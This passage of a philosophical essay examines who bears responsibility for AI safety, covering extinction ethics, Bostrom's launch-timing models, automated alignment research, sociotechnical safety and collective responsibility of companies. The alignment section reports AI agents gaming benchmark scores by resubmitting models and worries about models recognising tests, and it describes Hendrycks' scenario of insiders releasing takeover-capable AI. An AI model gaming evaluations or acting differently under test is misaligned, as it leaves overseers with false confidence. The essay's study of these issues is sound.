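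The problem is less serious for the other grounds. Jonas's duty is not owed to any particular person, and longtermists compare whole futures, so neither argument requires Amina to be worse off than she would otherwise have been. Rawls's agreement can also avoid the problem if it protects whoever belongs to a later generation. And much of the harm from a reckless deployment in 2027 would fall on people who are already alive, such as today's six-year-olds, who will be 30 in 2050. Their existence does not depend on what the government decides.

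### Whom extinction wrongs

If AI killed everyone, the people who would have lived afterwards would never exist. In *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because someone who never exists can't reject a principle.

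On this view, an extinction in which everyone freely chose not to have children, and nobody suffered, would apparently wrong no one. Extinction by AI would be different because it would kill 8 billion people who had not agreed to the risk. Premise (1) is therefore true of extinction even if Finneron-Burns is right, but the 900 billion expected lives would then no longer strengthen the argument.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who both deny that preventing future happy lives is part of what makes extinction wrong. They challenge the pair's assumptions about merely possible people. Most people think that the misery a child would certainly suffer is a reason not to create that child, so it is odd if the happiness another child would enjoy is no reason to create that other child.

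Many philosophers nonetheless find it natural to think that we have reason to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people. Owen Clifton mentions this objection to the utilitarian view in a paper whose abstract Queen's University reproduces. He adds that a utilitarian cannot explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not, since a dystopia with enough people could contain more total happiness.

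Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that it is unclear what he means by "humanity". She imagines a virus, or a deep dependence on technology, that takes away people's intelligence. The species would survive, but without science, art or complex language, and many people would feel that humanity had ended. Frick thinks the value of humanity gives us reason to keep it flourishing, but does not require it to carry on in misery, so his view is useful for thinking about lock-in as well as extinction.

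### The cost of delay

If extinction wrongs only the living, then what the living could gain from AI also matters. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist and argues that they could gain so much from superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that even a high risk may be worth taking. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

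In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the medicine. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would fall to one in three.

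The developer can also wait for the system to become safer. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile only while the fall in risk makes up for the people who die in the meantime. By his formula, the developer should launch at once even if a two-year wait would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%, because each person can expect about 1,386 more years of life after an immediate launch and about 1,332 after the wait. Waiting looked better in the earlier calculation because medical advances would have to save 36 million lives a year to justify launching immediately. Bostrom assumes advances that would save nearly all of the 62 million people who die each year.

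Counting future people can reverse the result again. By waiting, people alive today would lose about 430 billion expected years of life, but 900 billion extra future lives would add 63 trillion years, even at 70 years each. Whether to delay therefore depends on whether possible future people count. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, points out that waiting also puts future lives at risk, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. He was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. In the example above, though, two years of waiting at a background risk of 0.1% a year would add only 0.2 percentage points of risk, far less than the 0.9 points that safety work removes.

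Bostrom's assumption about medicine is the easiest to question. He says that AI systems just short of superintelligence would probably not cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach the whole world. A superintelligence might discover the treatments sooner, but hospitals would still have to deliver them. The model also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, but few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom's later models allow for this risk aversion and for discounting, and in them the best wait is often somewhat longer.

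Averages also hide a conflict of interest. An 80-year-old with cancer has much more reason to want an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, who could wait ten years and probably still receive the cure. Launching early would expose the 20-year-old, without their consent, to a risk taken mainly for the benefit of others.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that he finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration even though its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom apparently replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. The paper supports no particular policy, but if forced to summarise, Bostrom would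 move quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system.

### The charge against utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks that reasoning about vast future welfare is itself dangerous. His *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that utilitarians inside AI companies might come to accept human extinction. Utilitarians count everyone's wellbeing equally, so if AI systems can be happy and could far outnumber us, a universe full of happy machines might be better by their standards than one that humans continue to run.

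Hendrycks allows that perhaps nobody at these companies would choose extinction, but he worries about a forced choice. If voters decided to keep humans in control of society, an employee who believes that AI systems would govern better, and would themselves have excellent lives, might regard the vote as a harmful form of lock-in. The employee might then release systems capable of taking over and accept some chance that humanity would die out. Hendrycks calls this an insider threat and suggests that the US government may eventually need to block the influence of such people.

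Hendrycks's evidence about actual employees is thin. He cites a single estimate, by the researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. He also quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, not with democracy.

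In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion among effective altruists, whose movement includes many utilitarians, one participant objects that the movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction. The participant also complains that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusion, much as a slave owner might have done. A utilitarian might doubt that machines can be happy, or fear that they would suffer.

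These replies do not remove the problem. If 900 billion future human lives justify caution, the same calculation could justify recklessness for the sake of a larger number of machine lives. A utilitarian can answer that an AI nobody can control is unlikely to produce a happy universe, but that answer would no longer hold if the control problem were solved. Jonas and Rawls offer firmer protection, because neither would let anyone trade away humanity or just institutions for greater total happiness.

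Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory under which a person's concern for others depends on how closely they are connected to her. It explains why a parent may favour her own child, and it does not imply that humanity should be replaced. But someone living a thousand years from now is barely connected to us, so the theory might give us little reason to protect them.

### What states have promised

Governments have accepted some responsibility towards future people without settling these disputes. In September 2024, world leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), an annex to the *Pact for the Future* (2024). The declaration defines future generations as all those who do not yet exist and will inherit the planet, and gives governments the primary role in safeguarding their "needs and interests".

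The declaration contains 13 pledges on subjects including peace, migration and health. The ninth commits states to gaining the benefits of new technologies and reducing their risks through effective and inclusive governance. States also promise to assess the long-term effects of their policies, analyse risks in advance and prepare better for global shocks. The text does not mention AI or human extinction and sets no limit on the risk that a government may allow a company to impose.

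The declaration also avoids saying that future people have rights, so the signatories don't have to decide whether someone like Amina could claim one. It is part of a General Assembly resolution, which makes it a political commitment and not a treaty, so no court can enforce it on behalf of people who do not yet exist. The Assembly will meet during its 83rd session, which begins in September 2028, to review what states have done.

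## The objection that AI safety is a technical problem

The UN declaration promises inclusive governance of new technologies. Many engineers would reply that a technology's safety does not depend on inclusion. Passengers do not help to design aircraft, and most do not know how they are built, but flying is very safe because engineers, test pilots and inspectors do their jobs well. If AI is similar, calling its safety everyone's responsibility only distracts the people who can make it safe.

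This objection combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

- Safety consists in properties that engineers can build into a model, such as honesty or a refusal to help criminals. Once they succeed, the model is safe wherever people use it.
- Only specialists can contribute. Finding out why a model lies takes years of training, and well-meaning amateurs mostly waste the specialists' time.
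- Involving more people slows the work down, or leads to statements so vague that everyone can sign them. The UN declaration is a fair example.

If all three are true, premise (3) of the central argument looks false, because a few engineers could prevent the harm alone. Everyone else might owe them funding, but not much more.

### Automated alignment research

Engineers have made real progress on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is right. They have begun to use AI for some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to work on ten common failures, including deception, social bias, leaks of private information, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

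For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model in runs of about half an hour. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents saw the scores but not the test questions, shared their findings, and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues threw out any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

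The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic, which employs or sponsors some of the researchers, reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was not quite fair. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, and because the scores were noisy, its lead was probably partly luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average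 human proposal closed 20%, but according to Anthropic the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

In a further experiment, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already reported in *A3* that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

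This is good evidence that specialists, human or artificial, can fix failures they know how to measure. But agents cannot improve a score on a test that nobody has written. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and most of the models were far smaller than commercial ones. In 39 of 1,601 attempts the agents cheated, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

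Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research that people cannot easily check. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests and judge what the results mean. If AI agents produce 100 studies that all find a new model honest, but every study uses a test that the model can recognise as a test, the 100 studies provide little more evidence than one, and a company might release the model with far too much confidence. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents trained to win human approval will tend to make mistakes that humans don't notice. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment so severe.

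These are reasons to doubt that engineers have solved the problem, but they don't suggest that anyone else could. Bowkis and colleagues themselves mainly call for better technical methods. To show that other people have a part to play, we need questions that even excellent engineering would leave open.

### Choosing the values

Chen and colleagues define a privacy violation as revealing or acting on personal information where the model "should not". Engineers could train a family's AI assistant to tell the parents when their 15-year-old daughter asks about contraception, or to keep her question private. They cannot find out which is right by running a benchmark, because whoever wrote the benchmark had to decide that first.

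In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides alignment into the technical problem of making a system reliably follow a set of values and the normative problem of deciding what those values should be. What he calls the simple thesis holds that engineers can solve the technical problem now and load in whatever values people choose later. Gabriel, then at DeepMind, doubts this. Engineers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. Maximising reward resembles utilitarianism, and it may be hard to make such a system respect individual rights. The choice of method may therefore favour some values over others before anyone has discussed them.

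Engineers could instead let the system learn its values from human behaviour. But they would still have to decide whose behaviour to use, including whether to leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists. People's behaviour also doesn't settle what they ought to do. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory.

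Gabriel's technical point is somewhat dated, because he was writing before today's chatbots. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that language models have shown promise at sorting actions into the categories that duty-based ethics uses. Gabriel's question about who should choose the values still applies, since a better training method doesn't settle whose morality a company should train for.

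*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found much less research on which values to choose for AI systems than on technical methods. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) adds that researchers often take their safety standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suit the people who will use the system.

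An engineer might answer that safety requires much less than morality, and D'Alessandro would agree. He calls an AI safe if it does not "unduly" harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that only a few researchers can reach is safe but immoral, while an AI devoted to the greatest happiness might be unsafe because it might sacrifice many people in experiments. He thinks that avoiding catastrophe should come first, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not an extinction. People can agree that an AI should not kill everyone without agreeing on a moral theory, so Gabriel's argument has much less force when the goal is to avoid catastrophe.

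For ordinary harms, however, almost everything depends on the word "unduly", whose meaning D'Alessandro leaves to engineers, regulators and ethicists. Obedience to the operator won't settle that meaning either because, as *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) points out, a system can do exactly what its operator intends and still conflict with public values. For example, a landlord might want software that finds tenants who are too poor to fight an eviction.

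### Where the harm happens

Even if everyone agreed on the values, engineers could not build all of safety into a model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to persuade someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email might say only that a project is due and that the details are in the attached file. The danger is in the file, which the model never sees, so the only way to stop the model from helping with phishing is to stop it from writing emails. They think email scanners and lists of malicious sites are a better defence, and most of the people who run those do not build models.

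The same problem arises with disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of real news stories and then add the misleading context himself.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly discussing deliberate or careless misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the wider system or the setting where people use it.

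This compromise seems right. If a model deceives its own user, an email scanner won't help. Such faults matter more than they did in 2024, because companies now let AI agents act for long periods without supervision. But the compromise still contradicts the claim that safety depends only on the model's properties. A laboratory could do its part perfectly and an email provider could still let the attack through. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, because the challenge changes with the society around the system. So premise (3) still holds, at least for misuse.

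### Who sets the acceptable risk

Engineers don't decide alone how safe an aircraft has to be. Regulators require that a failure likely to destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which by convention means less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can calculate whether a design meets that figure, but not whether the figure should be ten times stricter if that makes tickets more expensive, or how much danger is fair to people who live beside the runway and never fly.

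Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* likewise describes conventional safety science as keeping risk within an acceptable threshold. With AI, someone still has to set that threshold and decide whose safety comes first. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, note that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Stated or not, that is a choice about whose safety comes first. Lazar and Nelson argue that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the dangers. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, safety engineering has long taken this approach, so the aircraft comparison partly supports the sociotechnical view.

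Regulators are specialists too, but knowing about metal fatigue doesn't make someone a better judge of what risk is fair. Legal Planet's *When Stay in Your Lane Is Wrong* (2021) makes the same point about public health experts, who know more about disease than other people but have no special authority over the values involved in a policy. A post on the philosophy blog *Philosophy, et cetera* (2021) agrees that scientists have no expertise in weighing trade-offs, but argues that they tend to be too cautious, for example about medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The public might therefore choose more risk if it had more say over AI.

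Scientists have often shared decisions about new technologies with others. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* examines nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, biotechnology in the 1970s, and lie detectors and other forensic methods. In each case, scientists had great influence but never sole control. Shared control is therefore normal, though these cases don't show that it works well.

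The automated researchers also complicate the claim that only specialists can contribute. The agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, so specialists may soon have less to add to the search for training methods. Chen and colleagues expect humans to keep choosing or building the benchmarks. That also takes expertise, but a nurse or a benefits claimant may know better than an engineer which failures are worth testing for.

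### Speed and dilution

Involving more people has costs. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky wants different names for preventing extinction and for making sure that banks' AI lends fairly, because different problems need different thinking. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US federal agency that protects workers from physical harm, also had to fight discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He also fears that efforts to prevent AI-assisted bioweapons will lose political support if people associate them with arguments about diversity.

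Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that AI safety had a broad meaning from the start and that the British government had tried to narrow it. Whoever is right about the history, the workplace example supports precise names and separate bodies, since the United States already has other agencies that fight discrimination and limit pollution. This arrangement shares responsibility instead of leaving everything to one group.

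A narrow definition also has drawbacks. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that a technical focus helps developers evade accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue, using their phishing example, that a company that searches hard for ways to misuse its own model may find one it cannot fix, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. They therefore want outsiders to lead such tests. These arguments are a reason not to let developers be the only judges of the technical view, though they do not make it false.

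The complaint that wider involvement slows decisions is harder to answer, because it is often correct. Nobody should hold a public consultation before repairing a security hole. The case for consultation is stronger when a rule sets how much risk a whole population must accept, because the rule may last for years and people will resist it if they had no say. Even so, delay can lead to deaths, as Bostrom's calculations illustrate, so wider involvement has to improve the decision enough to justify the wait.

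### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that good safety work could make matters worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip but not save her. With the chalk she will only fall from higher up, so you should refuse. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

(i) AI will at some point fail badly, in an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

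(ii) The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.

(iii) Safety work increases the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.

(iv) We should not do what we expect to make things go worse.

Therefore we should not do the safety work.

They do not object to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

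An optimist will deny (i) and say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is very hard to achieve, while destruction takes no precision. They think using AI for protection would not be enough, because even a brief period in which AI's power to harm exceeded its power to protect could be disastrous.

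The more people a later failure would kill, the less likely it must be for safety work that prevents an earlier failure to reduce expected deaths. Suppose safety work would prevent a failure that kills 10,000 people but might allow a later one that kills 50,000. The work reduces expected deaths if the chance of the later failure is below 1 in 5. If the later failure would kill all 8 billion people, the chance has to be below 1 in 800,000.

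But this assumes that the early failure removes the later danger. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, whereas AI companies might repair the system and carry on. The later failure could then still happen, and the first 10,000 deaths would not have prevented it. Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this reply, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack will be much bigger, but you should obviously still save it. They respond that an AI catastrophe is not certain, that an early disaster might lead people to take precautions, and that an AI which seems safe may attract money and so make the catastrophe happen sooner. These are all possible, but they admit that the overall effect is then complicated, and their argument no longer gives a general reason to refuse safety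 work.

Others reply that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a terrible failure, but Cappelen and colleagues regard this as a dangerous gamble. One can also deny (ii) by preparing to limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such measures rely on the same fallible people, cannot bring back the dead, and may delay a failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because they would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

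Even if the argument succeeded, it would not support leaving safety to engineers. It would mean that better safeguards alone could not protect us, and that somebody had to stop AI from becoming more capable. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the consequences might include bans on some research or restrictions on hardware, which only governments could impose on a whole industry.

### Sorting the questions in a hospital

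Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Of the 50,000 people who arrive each year, 1,000 have a condition that will kill them within hours without treatment. At a cautious setting, the system marks 10,000 patients as urgent and misses 20 of the 1,000. At a more selective setting, it marks 5,000 as urgent and misses 60.

Measuring those numbers is a technical job. So is finding out whether the system works as well on patients from another region, whether a spelling mistake changes someone's place in the queue, and whether an attacker could alter the results.

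Choosing between the settings is a moral question. The cautious setting catches 40 more dangerous cases but puts 5,000 more people in the urgent queue, so other patients in pain will wait longer. Suppose also that the selective setting misses 30 of the 750 dangerously ill patients who speak English (4%) and 30 of the 250 who need an interpreter (12%). The hospital could mark patients who need an interpreter as urgent at a lower level of estimated risk. This would narrow the gap, but it would also send some of them ahead of English speakers with the same estimated risk. More data might eventually remove the dilemma, but until then someone has to decide what is fair.

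The hospital also has to settle institutional questions that matter as much as the model does: whether a nurse rechecks the patients the system ranks low, whether she has the time and authority to overrule it, who finds out if a patient goes home and dies there, and whether anyone can switch the system off at three in the morning. The same model at the same setting could be deadly in a hospital with one nurse on duty for the whole night, while a nurse who rechecks everyone each half hour may catch most of the 60 missed cases.

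Some questions belong to more than one group. Whether 20 missed cases are acceptable depends partly on whether the hospital could hire another nurse instead. An engineer who ships the system with a default setting has also answered the moral question, perhaps without noticing it.

### Expertise and the division of labour

The objection is right that most people should not do most of the technical work. Patients should not vote on how to measure the system's error rate, and a doctor who distrusts the engineers' figure needs evidence against it. Expertise is a good reason to divide the labour and defer to specialists about facts.

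That is compatible with a shared duty. If one of Schwenkenbecher's five strangers at the car crash is a doctor, she should give the first aid, and the others should defer to her on how to stop the bleeding. They still have to secure the road and call an ambulance, because she cannot do everything at once. Similarly, engineers can reduce a model's errors, but they cannot staff the hospital at night or decide for the patients how long a wait is fair. At a workshop described by Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar said the best hope of setting goals such as "safety" is to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

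Expertise also gives specialists more responsibility. For example, patients and doctors cannot weigh missed cases against longer waits until the developer tells them how many cases the system misses.

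## Whether a group can have a moral duty

When patients say that a developer ought to publish its system's error rate, they usually mean the company, not a particular engineer. Under premise (4), agents who can prevent a wrong only by acting together share a duty to prevent it. Most of the agents who could prevent unsafe deployment are organisations, so this premise also assigns duties to organisations. Some philosophers deny that an organisation can have a duty at all. Others think that a company can have one, but doubt that several companies can share a duty if they have never agreed to do anything together.

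Two cases help to separate these doubts. In the first, a single AI company has to decide whether to release a new model, and its board can make that decision on its behalf. In the second, all the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) could together keep dangerous models off the market, but they have no common board to decide for them.

### Why a company might be an agent

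The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three features that, for French, distinguish a company from a crowd: a procedure for making decisions, enforced standards of conduct that are stricter than those for people in general, and defined roles that give certain people certain powers. An AI company normally has all three. Its board weighs up a launch, its staff follow security rules that don't bind anyone else, and its chief executive can cancel the launch.

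French adds that some descriptions can be true only of groups. For example, a club can disband, but a single member can't. Smiley replies in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs* that blame is different because a single person can also be to blame. So the existence of things that only groups can do doesn't prove that a group can deserve blame.

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to achieve those goals in light of what it represents. Companies meet this definition, but so do thermostats, which aren't morally responsible for what they do. List thinks that to bear responsibility, an agent must also be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgments, with access to the relevant information and control over what it does. A company could build these abilities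 into its procedures, for example by requiring a review of possible harms before every release and giving the board the power to stop any release that fails the review.

List argues that describing groups as agents is more than a manner of speaking, because social scientists cannot do without it. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit based on their beliefs about the market. If we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have some reason to believe that it really has the property. But economists may treat a firm as one agent merely because it is convenient, just as biologists can usefully describe a gene as selfish without supposing that it wants anything. List concedes that the economic explanations are somewhat simplistic and that other considerations could defeat his conclusion.

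### A board at odds with itself

A better-known argument concerns the way groups make up their minds. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, discuss three judges who must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The same pattern of votes could arise on the board of an AI company. Suppose three directors agree that the company should release a model if, and only if, testing is complete and the safeguards are adequate. They then disagree about the facts:

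| Director | Is testing complete? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. But if the board decides every question by majority vote, its position will be that both conditions hold and that the company should not release the model, which contradicts the rule that all three directors accept. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

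The board could vote only on the two conditions, whether testing is complete and whether the safeguards are adequate, and let the rule decide release. It would then release a model that two of the three directors want to hold back. If it voted only on release, it would hold the model back but could not give a reason that most directors accept, because most think testing is complete and most think the safeguards are adequate. It could also keep the vote against release and overturn the majority on one of the conditions.

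List and Pettit prove that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers to questions connected like these if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, gives every member the same weight, and handles every question in the same way.

A board that worries about safety might stop handling every question in the same way, and treat a condition as met only if all three directors think it is, and as unmet otherwise. In the example, neither condition would count as met, so the model would stay unreleased and the board would be consistent. But one nervous director could block every release. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, sets unanimity aside because groups that required it could not agree on many pressing questions. Failing to agree is less of a drawback when it only keeps a doubtful model off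 the market.

Pettit also points out that the dilemma can develop over time, even in a group whose members never discuss their reasons. In January, a majority of the board promises customers that a model will launch on 1 June. In March, a different majority promises the public that outside experts will have 60 days with every model before launch. The model is not ready for the experts until 1 May, so the company cannot keep both promises, even if each still has majority support. If the company followed the latest vote on each question, nobody could rely on what it said. It has to check new decisions against old ones and openly revise whatever no longer fits. Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason" and thinks that groups which do it have minds of their own.

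The dilemma does show that a company's position can differ from what most of its directors think. It can even differ from what all of them think. List describes a court that has to answer three questions. The board would be in the same situation if it added a third condition for release, that the company has secured the model against theft. If each director thinks a different condition is unmet, all three oppose release. Yet each condition still gets two votes out of three, so a board that votes only on the conditions will release the model. If people are responsible only for outcomes they voted for, none of the directors is responsible for what happens next. List concludes that we cannot always divide a group's responsibility among its members.

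The directors have a weaker excuse than this suggests. They can see the result before the company acts on it, and any of them could ask for another vote. If three people follow a rule to an outcome that each of them thinks is dangerous, all three have done something wrong. List himself mentions that people may bear some responsibility for an outcome they didn't vote for. A procedure can also produce a surprising result without being an agent. The scoring rules of the decathlon, for example, can produce a champion who came first in none of the ten events. The dilemma is a strong reason for a company to design its procedures carefully, but a weaker reason to think that the company is an agent in its own right.

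### The ferry that nobody sank

In 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. As List recounts, an inquiry found that the company running the ferry was extremely careless about safety at every level. But nobody was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths, because the law required a guilty individual and the carelessness was the whole organisation's. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems no one can fairly be held responsible.

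List warns that there may be nobody to blame for a harm, for example when an unforeseeable surge of pedestrians causes a stampede and nobody has behaved badly. We therefore can't conclude that the company was responsible just by assuming that somebody must have been. We need independent grounds for thinking that it was an agent with access to the facts and a real alternative.

List suggests that governments should license powerful organisations only if they have procedures that make them fit to bear responsibility. A company whose board never hears about safety problems should not run ferries, or presumably release frontier models. People who doubt that companies are agents could also support this, because the same procedures would show which director knew about a danger and could have acted.

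### The case for individuals only

Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, held that nobody can be morally responsible for what somebody else does, and he was as certain of this as of any ethical principle. He argued that if people literally shared responsibility, everyone would be implicated in everyone else's actions, and it would be hard to say that anyone had behaved better or worse than anyone else. He called the idea barbarous. He accepted that a teacher who cannot find the culprits may sometimes have to punish the whole class, and that countries may have to impose sanctions on an aggressor. But he regarded these as practical measures that do not make everyone who suffers from them guilty, such as the babies in a country under sanctions.

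Narveson agrees with Lewis because he thinks only individuals have moral agency. On this view, a company has policies but no mind, so it cannot intend anything.

In another essay called *Collective Responsibility*, Cooper (1968) replied to individualists that people often blame a group without being willing or able to name the members they have in mind. He added that even if they could, a list of names would not mean the same thing. Smiley accepts that people talk this way but points out that they may be mistaken.

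Lewis's worry about fairness has limited force when applied to organised groups. List quotes Virginia Held, who wrote in 1970 that if an organised group is responsible for a failure, it does not follow that any particular member is. A receptionist who joined an AI company last week is not to blame for its untested model. She might still lose her job if a court fines the company heavily, but Lewis acknowledged that punishing a guilty individual usually harms innocent people too, such as his family, so this problem applies to punishment in general. The worry also concerns blame, whereas premise (4) concerns what agents ought to do from now on.

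The objection that companies have no minds is harder to answer. List agrees that a company has no experiences. He thinks this prevents it from having rights for its own sake, as people do, but not from being responsible. Smiley agrees with Lewis that groups cannot form intentions, because these are mental states, but she thinks intention is essential only to a Kantian conception of responsibility. On an Aristotelian view, blame depends partly on a community's standards, which a company might fail to meet even if it has no mind.

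Smiley's proposal works better for blame than for duty. We can blame a company after an accident without supposing that it thought about anything, but a duty has to guide somebody before the accident. Whenever a company does its duty, some person recognises what it ought to do and gives the order. An individualist can therefore translate a single company's duty into duties for the people who run it. List's own account of members' responsibility helps with this, because it distinguishes the managers who carry out a group's decisions, the directors and owners who authorise them, and the founders who design its procedures. For a single company, then, the two sides disagree more about what a duty is than about what anyone should do.

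### Strangers on a train

Even someone who thinks that each frontier developer is an agent may doubt that the whole set of them is one. In her 1970 article, Held asked whether a random collection of people could be morally responsible. Schmid (2016) discusses a version of her example in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*. A bully is beating a defenceless passenger in a subway car. He is stronger than any of the few witnesses, so anyone who intervened alone would be in danger. Two of them together could easily stop him, but nobody moves.

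Held thinks we would hold the whole collection responsible for failing to act as a group. They had no method of making decisions, but they could have created one, so they are responsible for not turning themselves into a group that could act.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this puzzling, because if each passenger is responsible for failing to organise, nothing is left for the collection to be responsible for. It also discusses another of Held's examples, in which three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg, and replies that he needed one sensible person to take charge. That is a fair reply about the bleeding man, since one person can tie a tourniquet, but it is less convincing about the bully, whom no one can stop alone.

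Schmid has a different objection. Suppose one passenger does everything she reasonably can. She calls the police, looks for someone to help her and asks the others directly, but they all avoid her eyes. She has done nothing wrong, even though the group she belongs to has failed to act. So a group's failure does not imply that every member has failed. Schmid thinks strangers can be responsible together if they are jointly aware of what they ought to be doing, and that in this case the responsibility passes to whoever refuses to help.

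On this account, the frontier developers are much closer to the passengers than humanity is, because there are only a few of them and they can easily talk to one another. Amodei and Altman have both discussed catastrophe in public, and each surely knows that the other has. Eight billion people have no comparable way to signal to one another. If one developer proposed common testing rules and the others ignored it, then by Schmid's reasoning the others would be responsible for the failure to organise, though the first developer would still have to test its own models.

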